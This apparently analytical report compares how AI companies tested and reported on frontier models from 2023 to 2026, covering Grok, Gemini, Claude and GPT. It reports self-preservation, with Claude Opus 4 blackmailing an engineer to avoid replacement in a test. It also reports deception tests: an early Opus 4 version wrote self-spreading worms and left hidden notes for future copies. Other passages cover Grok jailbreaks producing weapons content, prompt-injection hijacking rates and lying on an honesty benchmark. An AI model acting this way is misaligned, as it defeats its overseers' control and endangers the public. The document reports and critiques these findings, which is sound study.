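Google took a slower approach to Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro that considers several hypotheses before it answers. When Google presented Deep Think in May 2025, it said it was "taking extra time" for frontier safety evaluations because the model was "defining the frontier", according to SecurityBrief US. Two months earlier, Google had made a similar claim about how advanced Gemini 2.5 Pro was, but it released that model to the public immediately.

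Deep Think was considerably stronger than the standard model on some tasks. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* lists scores of 60.7% for Deep Think and 31.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Google gave Deep Think a separate card, which partly addresses Bankston's worry about variants, at least for one that was much more capable than the original.

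Google DeepMind published a separate safety report for Gemini 3 Pro, a flagship from the next generation. The report gave the full results of the frontier evaluations and Google's plans for reducing the risks, and the model card summarised both. Readers no longer had to wait for a technical report on the whole model family to see the dangerous-capability results. Google also revised its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 and April 2026.

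Google's commitment to outside testing is less firm. Google DeepMind says it will involve outsiders "where required or appropriate" to inform its approach. In a filing published by the OECD, Google wrote that it "may use additional external evaluators" if it needs their expertise to judge how close a model is to a critical level. Both statements let Google decide whether to involve outsiders, and neither includes the names and testing dates that the lawmakers had requested for every release.

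## xAI's Grok 3 and the missed deadline for a safety framework

xAI released Grok 3 on 17 February 2025 without a system card. Unlike OpenAI and Google, it had no earlier practice to depart from, because it hadn't published safety test results for its previous models either. Its clearer lapse concerned its safety framework. xAI published a draft on 10 February and promised an updated version within three months, but took six. The finished framework had only one numerical test for loss of control, and six days later xAI reported that one of its own models had failed it.

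### Grok 3's release

xAI presented Grok 3 late on a Monday night, in a livestream. It had used 10 to 15 times as much computing power to train the model as it had for Grok 2, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk's xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025). TechSpot (2025) reported the company's claim that Grok 3 outperformed products from OpenAI and DeepSeek. After such claims, xAI could hardly have argued that Grok 3 fell outside the Seoul commitments.

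In its announcement, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), xAI called the model both "our most advanced model yet" and "an early preview". The second label might have supported the argument Google made about Gemini 2.5 Pro, that a preview needs no report. But Google eventually published a report on its model, whereas xAI had still published none on Grok 3 six months later.

xAI disclosed almost nothing about how it had tested the model. The Marketing AI Institute thought the company had skipped the usual weeks or months of red-teaming, because early users so easily got Grok 3 to produce material that other models refuse to write. One user reported getting hundreds of pages of instructions for making chemical weapons. The episode also appears in the OECD's catalogue of AI incidents, under the title *Grok 3 AI Sparks Chemical Weapons and Censorship Controversy* (2025), but the entry draws on press reports.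 A model can write many pages of chemistry that would not work, so the length of the answer says little about the danger.

In *Grok Grok*, Zvi Mowshowitz called Grok 3 "trivial to jailbreak" and described xAI's attempts to fix its problems after the launch as rather blunt, though he credited the company with being open about some of them. None of this proves that xAI did no testing, since it may have tested the model, found the weak safeguards and released it anyway.

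xAI later conceded part of the criticism. In its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), it wrote that previous generations of Grok had been willing to help with serious crimes and that attackers could hijack them with injected instructions. If xAI knew this in February, it should have told the businesses and users who were about to rely on Grok 3. If it didn't know, its tests had missed something that users found very quickly.

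Earlier Grok models had no safety report either. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) states that xAI released Grok 4 "and previous versions of the model" without disclosing any safety testing. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch blog, counts the Grok 4 model card of August 2025 as xAI's first. Since xAI wasn't publishing safety reports before DeepSeek released R1, competition from DeepSeek can't explain why it published none for Grok 3. That competition may have led xAI to test Grok 3 less or release it sooner, but outsiders can't check without a record of how long xAI tested its earlier models.

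### The draft framework

Press accounts disagree about where the draft framework appeared. In *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, Çelebi (2025) wrote that xAI released it "at the AI Seoul Summit in February", but the Seoul summit took place in May 2024. The draft is dated 10 February 2025, the day the next summit opened in Paris. That was also the deadline set in Seoul for frameworks, so xAI was just on time with a draft.

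xAI (2025) covered two kinds of risk in eight pages. One was malicious use, especially weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that could kill more than 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. These thresholds are far lower than those in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The other risk was loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

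xAI proposed to measure both with benchmarks and gave an example limit for each score. For malicious use it listed six tests of knowledge and skill, four in biology and two in hacking. For loss of control it suggested a limit on lying in a test called MASK, and limits on how strongly a model values gaining power or spreading systems similar to itself. It also proposed a minimum score for corrigibility, which here means a model's willingness to let people change its values.

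The draft was more concrete than most in one respect. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR notes that xAI relies on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most other companies with such policies. Anyone can check whether a model meets a numerical threshold, which is not true of OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

But the numbers were only examples. The limit for virology questions, for instance, was "X% (e.g. 15%)", and xAI wrote that it would choose the benchmarks and limits for malicious use in a future version. It also described its plans for preventing loss of control as "not yet fully developed".

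The example limits were also very low, and several were below what existing models had already scored. GPT-4 got 82.2% on a test of hazardous biology knowledge for which xAI suggested a limit of 65%. The limits make sense only if xAI meant to run the tests with its safeguards on, so that a model would score low by refusing to answer. Testing that way has the same weakness as the method OpenAI would drop two months later, because users can get around refusals. xAI did promise that internal and outside red teams would attack the safeguards, which would have addressed the problem if the teams were good enough.

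The draft's most important limit was that xAI expected it to apply only to "future models not currently in development". Although xAI had met the Seoul deadline, the draft didn't yet apply to any model, including those already available to the public and Grok 3, which xAI released a week later.

The second version of xAI's draft is dated 20 February, three days after Grok 3's launch (xAI, 2025). It was nearly identical to the first, but xAI had added an exception that let Grok answer dangerous requests if the information was already easy to find, for example through an internet search. The exception is reasonable for a single fact from a textbook but harder to defend for a long answer that collects and orders many such facts, since finding and combining the information can be much of the work.

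### The missed deadline

Three months from the first draft was 10 May. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that xAI had not published the update by then, as Çelebi reported on 14 May. The second draft repeated the promise of an update "within three months", which could be counted from 20 February, moving the deadline to 20 May. xAI missed that date too and is not known to have explained the delay.

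The Midas Project had already criticised xAI in February. A press release in the Journal of Cyber Policy, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), named xAI, Meta and Mistral AI among the majority of signatories that had not fully kept their Seoul commitments. xAI was therefore not unusual in falling short, but it had set the May deadline itself.

The delay had a practical consequence for xAI, which released its next major model in July before finishing its framework. Some people who worry about AI risk would say that little was lost, because they think safety frameworks rarely stop a company from doing anything, and that may be true of many frameworks.

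### Grok 4 and its critics

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, again without a system card. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports that it took more than ten times as much processing power to train as the previous version. The day before the launch, a previous version of Grok had praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in public posts on X, the social network. xAI apologised on 12 July.

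Researchers at two rival companies then criticised xAI publicly. Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal* quotes Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave at OpenAI, who complained that xAI had released no information about any safety tests. He said it was unclear whether Grok had received any safety training, and that even DeepSeek-R1, which is easy to jailbreak, "at least sometimes requires jailbreak".

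Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless". He said that Google and OpenAI also had problems with safety reports, but that they at least did something to assess models before release and documented what they found, whereas xAI did not.

Both men work for competitors, as Barak pointed out, but their complaint about the missing documents was easy to confirm. Marks's suggestion that xAI had done no testing was harder to confirm. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety and an adviser to xAI, called it "false" and said the company had run dangerous-capability tests on Grok 4. He gave no results, and xAI did not answer when Nolan asked whether a system card existed.

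If Hendrycks was right, xAI's lapse, like Google's in March, was in reporting rather than testing, though Google had at least said that a report was coming. The public also had reason to wonder how thorough xAI's tests had been, because soon after the launch users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering questions on subjects such as Israel and Palestine.

xAI explained that the model reasoned that it had no opinions as an AI, and so looked up what its maker or Musk had said. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI changed the model's instructions and published the changes. Dangerous-capability tests would not have caught either fault, because they measure things like knowledge of virology. A few days of ordinary questions from testers probably would have.

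US lawmakers also wrote to xAI about the antisemitic posts. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, they asked which safety tests xAI completes before it updates Grok. A system card would normally contain this information.

### What xAI published in August

xAI's finished Risk Management Framework and its model card for Grok 4 are both dated 20 August, six weeks after the model's launch. According to the card, xAI ran several of the benchmarks from its February draft on Grok 4 with the safeguards removed, and the model scored far above every example limit.

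| Benchmark | Example limit in the draft | Comparison score in the draft | Grok 4 without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical virology (VCT) | 15% | 22.1% (expert virologists) | 60–71% |
| Finding mistakes in lab protocols (BioLP-bench) | 20% | 38.4% (experts) | 44–47% |
| Hazardous biology knowledge (WMDP-Bio) | 65% | 82.2% (GPT-4) | 87–88% |
| Hazardous hacking knowledge (WMDP-Cyber) | 50% | 55.3% (GPT-4) | 79% |
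| Hacking challenges (Cybench) | 30% | 35% (best model of 2024) | 43% |

These scores didn't break the draft's rules, since xAI had never adopted the limits and seems to have intended them for models with safeguards on. The comparison with experts is also inexact, because xAI used only the text questions from the virology test. But xAI concluded that Grok 4's abilities in biology "significantly exceed human expert baselines", and it had sold access to the model for six weeks before telling the public.

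Because the model is so capable, its safety depends on its safeguards. xAI said it had put filters against biological and chemical weapons on all its products. It reported that Grok 4 answered at most 1% of several thousand clearly harmful requests, even when xAI added common jailbreaks. In a separate test where the model could also take actions, it carried out 14% of harmful tasks. xAI did not describe any attempt by skilled people to defeat the filters. Such an attempt would have provided better evidence than a fixed list of requests.

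The refusal results also reveal little about Grok 4 as it was in July, because xAI tested the versions "now available to our customers", with safeguards in place by August. xAI did not say in the card when it ran the tests. On hacking, it cited an outside tester, which it did not name, that had found Grok 4 less capable than a human professional at carrying out complete attacks.

The framework (xAI, 2025) covered biological and chemical weapons in more detail than the draft. With help from SecureBio, RAND and other organisations, xAI had identified five steps towards such a weapon, including getting around controls on supplies, and it said its filters blocked detailed help with these steps. xAI said it would release a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions from a set developed with SecureBio. The Grok 4 card contains no score labelled as the result of that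 test.

xAI weakened other parts of the draft. It removed the limits on hazardous knowledge and hacking, and the promise to have outside red teams attack the safeguards. In February, xAI had written that it "would immediately notify" the police of an imminent catastrophe involving its systems. By August, it had changed this to "may notify", if it thought this was warranted. A company may prefer such wording because no one can plan for every emergency, but it leaves outsiders with little to hold xAI to.

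*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks and gave them a median score of about 18%. It found that their wording was often so vague that it was difficult to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. At the end of December, xAI (2025) replaced its August framework with one written to comply with a new California law.

### The honesty test for loss of control

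The August framework set one numerical threshold for loss of control. xAI would release a model only if its "dishonesty rate" on the MASK benchmark was below 1 in 2.

MASK consists of 1,000 questions that test whether a model will say something it doesn't believe when pressured to lie. In one, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo who must persuade tourists to visit, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The tester also asks the model the same question in a neutral setting. If the model tells the tourist yes but answers no in the neutral setting, it has lied. The dishonesty rate is the share of all questions on which the model contradicts a belief it holds consistently. Refusals and evasions don't count as lies, so a model with a rate of 49% could pass while answering far fewer than half the questions honestly.

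Grok 4 scored 43% and passed. The Grok 4 card attributes part of this to an instruction to be honest, which reduced the model's lying.

AI Lab Watch objected that MASK "has almost nothing to do with" catastrophic misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend and does great harm. The objection seems right. A model that tells a tourist about mammoths is doing what its instructions push it to do. A model that hid aims of its own would be more worrying, and it would have good reason to answer honestly in a test. xAI acknowledged in the framework that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Even if MASK did measure the danger well, it is hard to see why xAI should accept a model that lies up to half the time.

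Stein-Perlman wrote that xAI hadn't replied to his criticism and that he had heard no disagreement from others. xAI's best defence is in its framework, where it described loss-of-control scenarios as speculative and hard to specify. It also pointed out that many of them require a model that is very good at hacking, an ability it already measured as part of its testing for malicious use. That is a fair reason to think Grok 4 posed little loss-of-control risk, whatever its score on MASK. But xAI set no limit on hacking ability in the August framework, so the argument wouldn't have stopped it from releasing a more capable model later.

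xAI also argued that it could watch Grok's public conversations on X and respond quickly when something went wrong. The Hitler posts in July support this only in part. People noticed them at once because they were public, but they noticed after the harm, and nobody else can see most private conversations with Grok. A model that was hiding its aims would presumably be careful in public too.

Hendrycks co-wrote both MASK and the virology test, which may help explain why xAI chose them. MASK is useful for its original purpose of testing whether a model will mislead people when a business or user wants it to. xAI said it planned to add limits based on other benchmarks.

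### A model over the limit

xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) is dated 26 August, six days after the framework. The model, which writes computer code, had a dishonesty rate of 71.9% on MASK, well above the framework's limit of 50%.

xAI released the model anyway. It wrote in the card that the result did "not currently pose serious concerns" because it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. It also thought the model posed a low risk because its dangerous abilities were weaker than Grok 4's. For example, it scored 28.7% on the virology test and solved 22.5% of the hacking challenges. On the other hand, attackers managed to hijack it in 26.9% of attempts in one test, compared with 2% for Grok 4, which matters for a model that reads and changes files on its own.

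The model's limited abilities are a reasonable argument for releasing it, but the framework had no exception to the MASK limit for coding models or weak ones. xAI had included a broader clause allowing that the benefits of a particular type of release might outweigh a bad benchmark result. It could have used that clause and explained its reasoning, but it mentioned neither the clause nor the limit in the model card.

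xAI did disclose the score, and it wrote that it had evaluated the model before release, which it had not said about Grok 4. Outsiders could see that the company had broken its own rule only because it had published both the rule and the result. On its *Trust & Safety* page, xAI now says it publishes a detailed model card for each of its frontier models.

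## Anthropic's Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 as a contrast

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 in February 2025 and Claude 4 in May, and published a detailed system card for each on launch day. It faced the same competition as OpenAI, Google and xAI, so competition alone was not enough to make a company publish late. Anthropic's testing is harder to judge than its reporting. Some of its test results fit poorly with its conclusions, and it narrowed one of its security requirements eight days before it released Claude 4.

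### Two system cards on launch day

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out on 24 February, five weeks after DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI, a research group, ranks models by overall ability. Its entry *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* lists the model at 141 points, the same as OpenAI's o1 and two more than R1. Anthropic's best model was only slightly ahead of one that anyone could download, so the company had as much reason to hurry as its rivals.

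In its launch post for Claude 3.7, Anthropic referred readers to the model's system card. Zvi Mowshowitz called the card a "refreshing change from many recent releases" in *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7*. The card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was nearly three times as long, as Willison (2025) noted in *System Card*.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 24 February 2025 | 22 May 2025 |
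| System card | Same day, 43 pages | Same day, 123 pages |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous AI research | The same |
| Other tests | Harmful requests, child safety, bias, hidden instructions, honesty of the model's reasoning | The same, plus deception, blackmail, self-preservation and the model's welfare |
| Government testers before release | US AI Safety Institute, UK AI Security Institute | The same, for Opus 4 |
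| Other outsiders | Deloitte's biosecurity staff | Deloitte's biosecurity staff; Apollo Research, on an early version of Opus 4 |

Anthropic could publish so promptly partly because it had started testing early. It tested six versions of Claude 3.7, from one with very little fine-tuning to the final model, and reported the highest score any version achieved to its leadership. According to the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the early rounds also helped Anthropic fix problems with the tests before training ended. OpenAI followed a similar routine with o3.

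Early testing works less well for slow experiments, such as trials with human participants. Anthropic didn't repeat its human trials on the final Claude 3.7. It checked only that the final model's automated scores were in the same range as those of the earlier version the participants had used.

Both system cards have gaps. Anthropic named the American and British government institutes but published none of their findings, just as OpenAI had done with o3. It also keeps the results of the US Department of Energy's nuclear tests secret and relies on the two institutes to test for chemical weapons risks. For Claude 3.7, it promised to publish its sabotage tests later. Google similarly delayed publication, on a larger scale, with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

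Anthropic did not name METR among its outside testers for either launch. It sent METR its internal report on Claude 3.7's abilities for comment. After the launch of Claude 4, METR reviewed a report on the risk that Opus 4 would cause a catastrophe by acting against its developers' wishes. Anthropic (2025) called this review a pilot and let METR read the passages it had removed from the public version. This gave METR unusually deep access to a company's reasoning, but the review came too late to affect the launch.

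In August 2025 Anthropic published another card, for Claude Opus 4.1. The company's own rules did not require new dangerous-capability tests for such a small update, but it ran automated ones anyway and reported them. OpenAI, by contrast, had published no card for GPT-4.1.

### Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sorts protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic's earlier models had all needed only ASL-2, which includes training a model to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 is for models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a weapon of mass destruction.

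Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude 4 calls the use of ASL-3 for Opus 4 a "precautionary, provisional action". Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need ASL-3 safeguards, but it could no longer rule that out. The word "precautionary" slightly overstates how free the choice was, because Anthropic's policy requires the higher level unless the company has determined that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold. Without that determination, Anthropic had to add the safeguards or hold back the model.

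Much of the doubt came from a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use only the internet, while the others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. Deloitte's graders gave the control group an average score of 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42%, and the Opus 4 group 63%, or 2.53 times the control group's score.

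Anthropic had decided beforehand that a factor of 2.8 or less kept the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, and every participant's plan contained errors that would have made it fail, but Anthropic thought the result was too close to the limit.

That caution seems right. With groups this small, a control score of 22% instead of 25% would have put Opus 4's factor over 2.8. The factor also depends heavily on the marking scheme. Claude 3.7 got about 2.1 in February, but only 1.53 after Deloitte revised the scheme. If the same ratio held for Opus 4, its factor under the old scheme would have been about 3.5.

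The new safeguards included classifiers, separate AI models that monitor conversations and block detailed help with these weapons. Anthropic explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had started preparing the safeguards before it knew Opus 4 would need them. They do not cover other kinds of misuse, and they are meant to stop jailbreaks that work repeatedly across a long series of questions, not every jailbreak. They also use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions.

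### Blackmail and Apollo Research's advice

The Claude 4 card contains several results that a company worried only about its image might have left out. In one test, Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails implying that an engineer was about to replace it with another AI model and was having an affair. Even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and having the same values, Opus 4 tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs.

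Anthropic designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement, and told it to consider the long-term consequences for its goals. When it had other options, Opus 4 strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. The 84% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often the model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. Opus 4 did, however, resort to blackmail more readily than earlier Claude models.

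Pre-release testing found that early versions of Opus 4 would order fentanyl and stolen identities, and even look for weapons-grade nuclear material, if a developer's instructions told them to be a shopping assistant for the dark web. Anthropic investigated and discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning data that dealt with harmful instructions of this kind. After restoring the data and making several other changes, it judged Opus 4 about as cautious as its earlier models.

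Apollo Research, which Anthropic had hired to look for sabotage and deception, tested one of these early versions and found more strategic deception than in any other frontier model it had studied. The model tried to write self-spreading computer worms, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself, though Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice. Apollo advised against deploying that version "either internally or externally".

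Anthropic agreed that the behaviour was "highly concerning" and said it had seen much the same in its own tests. It attributed the behaviour mainly to the model's readiness to obey harmful instructions, a problem it had not yet fixed. It also pointed out that most of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and that details such as a firm called "SocialMedia Co." made the tests artificial.

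Anthropic did not release the version that Apollo had warned about, so it did not simply override the advice. But it had no results from the same tests on the final model. It believed the final version behaved roughly like other released models, based on its own tests of similar scenarios. OpenAI's sources had complained about the same problem of testing checkpoints instead of final models. A second round of testing by Apollo would have been the obvious way to resolve it.

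Anthropic also published Apollo's advice and its own mistake with the fine-tuning data. Both are harder to use as advertising than frightening results, which may make a model look powerful.

### Results that fit poorly with the conclusions

Anthropic's case for keeping Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 is weaker than its case for moving Opus 4 to ASL-3. Most of its tests are meant to rule out dangerous abilities. If a model scores below a set threshold, Anthropic can conclude that it lacks the ability, but a high score doesn't settle whether the model has it.

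Sonnet 4 did not score low enough on several of the tests. On two long virology tasks it scored 0.55 and 0.635, within the range of 0.5 to 0.8 where Anthropic's rules call for further evaluation. On VCT, the virology test that xAI used for Grok 4, it beat the experts' average, the threshold Anthropic had set. Anthropic set that test aside as "saturated" because Claude 3.7 had already passed the threshold. That is a fair reason to stop using the test to compare models, but scoring above the threshold is still not evidence that Sonnet 4 is safe.

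The decision about Sonnet 4 therefore relied largely on the human trial and on Deloitte's experts, who thought it clearly less capable than Opus 4. Its factor of 1.70 in the trial is well below 2.8 and would probably have stayed below it under the old marking scheme. However, the participants used an earlier and probably weaker version of Sonnet 4. Anthropic planned more tests but did not expect them to change its decision.

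Opus 4 presents a similar difficulty. It scored 0.83 on the first virology task, above the 0.8 that Anthropic treats as a sign that a model needs ASL-3. This matters less because Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway.

Anthropic decided that Opus 4 did not need the next level, ASL-4, based partly on a survey of four of its own researchers. None thought the model could fully replace a junior colleague. The sample was very small and the researchers were judging their own company's product, but the survey was only one of many tests, and Opus 4 did poorly on others.

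A report published promptly can also contain errors. Anthropic corrected the figures for one coding test in its *System Card* (2025) on 2 September, more than three months after the launch, and noted the change at the front of the revised edition.

### Changed and deleted promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May, eight days before the release of Claude 4. It narrowed the range of people that ASL-3 security must stop from stealing a model's weights. The previous version excluded only highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. The new one excludes all "sophisticated insiders", which in practice means anyone at the company with access to the systems that process the weights.

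Anthropic called this a "minor revision". It argued that model theft adds little to the main danger that ASL-3 addresses, which is an amateur getting help with a weapon. Critics replied that a stolen model could spread widely, and that nobody outside Anthropic knew how many employees the exception covered. Because of the timing, they also suspected that Anthropic's security had not met the old standard when the company concluded that Opus 4 might need ASL-3, though no public evidence confirms this.

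Anthropic's security was stricter than the new text requires in at least one respect, because two people had to approve any access to the weights. But Anthropic invited suspicion, as OpenAI had in April, by amending the rule a week before it first had to follow it. It did at least list the change and publish a marked-up copy of the policy.

Garrison Lovely described an older change in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it trained a model that reached ASL-3, but it later dropped the promise. Anthropic replied that its current policy does set thresholds for ASL-4 and that it had tested Opus 4 against them before release. This reply largely addresses the safety concern, although Anthropic described its work on the biological part as "still preliminary". It is a weaker answer to the complaint about openness,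 because the change appeared only in a marked-up PDF and not in the summary on Anthropic's website.

Anthropic also deleted its page on the White House commitments. According to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), the Midas Project noticed the deletion, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that the company still intended to honour the commitments. Anthropic's conduct that spring supports Clark, at least on publishing reports. By July 2026, though, it was linking its system cards to the G7 code, the Seoul commitments and a Seoul business pledge without mentioning the White House commitments, which have the clearest duty to publish of the four.

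### What follows about competition

Anthropic's two launches show that a company under this much competition could publish its safety report on time. Competition may still have contributed to other companies' late reports by making lapses more likely, even though it wasn't enough to cause one at every company.

One company's example can't show how often competition leads to a lapse, but it is enough to disprove a claim about every company. OpenAI's own record provides a second comparison. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, then released o3 with a long one two days later. Its rivals can hardly have changed much in two days, so the difference most likely came from OpenAI's own view of which models deserved a report.

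A better objection is that Anthropic markets itself on safety. It says it wrote its policy partly as an example for other companies, and a missing system card would have embarrassed it far more than it embarrassed xAI. This is probably a large part of why Anthropic published on time. If so, a company's reputation can outweigh the pressure to hurry, which supports the conclusion that competition alone did not decide when reports appeared. Still, a company with a different reputation might not have acted the same way.

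Publishing a report is also a fairly easy promise to keep, particularly for a company that has already run the tests. The ASL-3 safeguards took more effort, and Anthropic adopted them while its rivals were releasing models at least as quickly. Anthropic later credited its policy with pushing it to build the safeguards.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its most demanding pledge, which was not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Futurism quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Competition therefore did eventually change Anthropic's behaviour, but the pledge it dropped could have stopped its work altogether, and it continued to publish system cards.

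The contrast is least useful on testing time. Anthropic did not disclose in either card how long its testing took or how long the government institutes had. Outside testers had one week with Sonnet 4, less than half the time METR had with o3. Anthropic's staff may have faced deadlines much like those OpenAI's testers complained about. Anthropic's example is evidence that competition does not fully explain the late and missing reports, but it gives no reason to think that its testers were less rushed.

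## Testing and reporting before DeepSeek-R1

Most of the lapses of spring 2025 had precedents in 2023 and 2024. In May 2024 OpenAI compressed its dangerous-capability tests of GPT-4o into one week, and it published the system card about three months after the launch. Many of the results in its December 2024 system card for o1 came from a different version of the model. Even GPT-4, the critics' usual example of patient testing, reached the public through Microsoft's Bing five weeks before OpenAI announced it. All of this predates DeepSeek's R1, so R1 can't have caused it. But companies also published several full reports on launch day in those years. The record is also incomplete, because fewer people were checking and the companies had promised less.

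### GPT-4 and its early use in Bing

OpenAI announced GPT-4 and published its system card on 14 March 2023, after about six months of testing. Windows Central writes that testers had "up to" six months, so some presumably had less. No later OpenAI model from 2023 or 2024 is known to have been tested for as long.

During those six months, however, Microsoft was already giving the public access to GPT-4. On 7 February 2023 it presented a new version of Bing with a built-in chatbot, but would not name the model behind it. In March it admitted that the chatbot had been running GPT-4 all along, as Neuron Makers recounts. Microsoft gave people access gradually, but after two weeks it said more than a million had it. They were using a version of GPT-4 before OpenAI had told anyone outside the company what its tests had found.

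According to Fortune (2023), the chatbot soon told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its real name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape from the search engine and that it was in love with him. Roose said the two-hour conversation had left him "deeply unsettled" (quoted in Mollman, 2023). OpenAI seems to have expected such problems. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about "inaccurate or bizarre" answers from the early model.

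Some people in India had used a troubled version of the chatbot months earlier. Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature there in late 2020, "based on earlier models", and a spokesperson told the New York Times that GPT-4 was not involved. But Madhyamam reports that Microsoft confirmed, after an investigation by The New Yorker, that it had tested GPT-4 in Bing in India. The test bypassed a joint board that OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to review models before release. Madhyamam also reports that OpenAI had advised against the test and that its leaders did not know about it at the time. These claims are hard to reconcile unless the advice came from less senior staff.

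This was mainly Microsoft's lapse, but some of OpenAI's directors held it against Sam Altman. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, recounts that Altman never told the board about the India test. He had also told the board in winter 2022 that the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes the test as one of the red flags that led the board to briefly fire Altman in November 2023. OpenAI disputes this. Its new chairman said in a statement quoted by PYMNTS that an independent review had found that product safety concerns were not the reason for the firing. That finding, even if correct, doesn't settle whether anyone followed the safety process.

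A similar dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023, became public in 2026 during Musk's lawsuit against the company. Tasha McCauley, a former director, testified that Altman had been dishonest about the model's launch and had wrongly cited OpenAI's legal department, according to a press report that Sarkari Forms copied. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had not told her the truth about whether the lawyers had exempted a GPT model from safety review. TokenFeed reports that she checked with the general counsel and made sure the model was reviewed anyway. Musk's lawyer, by contrast, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any review, according to Piedmont Exedra.

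Murati's account is more believable, because she was describing her own actions under oath and had no obvious reason to protect Altman on this point. If she was right, the review happened only because a senior colleague checked. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with Altman, but the case was largely about whether OpenAI had promised to remain a non-profit, so the verdict does little to settle the point. OpenAI also does not appear to have published a system card for GPT-4 Turbo, which would make it an early precedent for GPT-4.1, another improved model for developers that never got one.

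OpenAI did test GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in March 2023, and was willing to delay its own launch to do this. The released model had presumably had more safety training than the version Microsoft tried in India. But the public had access to a less finished version in Bing for five weeks before the launch. Any account that uses GPT-4 to show how carefully companies behaved before the race began should include this earlier release.

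### Google's Bard and the first Gemini models

Companies were already racing to release chatbots in early 2023. Google announced Bard on 6 February, a day before Microsoft presented the new Bing. The host of *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation*, a podcast episode with the former OpenAI director Helen Toner, said that ChatGPT's success had made Google "scramble" to release Bard. Altman argued at the time that companies should release such tools early, while they were still partly broken, because they needed the public's feedback to get them right. In April 2025, Google made much the same argument for experimental releases.

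Google released Bard cautiously, first to a small group of trusted testers. It was accurate to call this a limited trial, unlike the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google opened to all its free users within days. No agreement at the time required a safety report on Bard.

Google at first reported promptly on its Gemini models, publishing a technical report with Gemini 1.0 in December 2023 and another with Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024. Its researchers' dangerous-capability tests on Gemini 1.0 came out in a separate paper in March 2024, about three months after the release. A year later, Google again published dangerous-capability results after its main report, this time for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

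Google had also begun to release models without a card before R1 appeared. It opened an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash to the public in December 2024 and made the model generally available in February 2025. By early April, when Tulsee Doshi defended the missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google had still not published a card for 2.0 Flash. Doshi's rule was that a card comes with the finished product, but the finished version of 2.0 Flash had already been out for two months. R1 may have affected what Google did in February and March, but not its decision to open the model in December without a report.

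### GPT-4o's single week

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. It was the first major model the company tested under its Preparedness Framework of December 2023. That summer, The Washington Post reported that some of the safety staff had felt pressured to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the testing started. "We basically failed at the process," said one of the newspaper's three sources. The staff had expected the model to pass, but they objected that OpenAI was treating its new rules as an afterthought.

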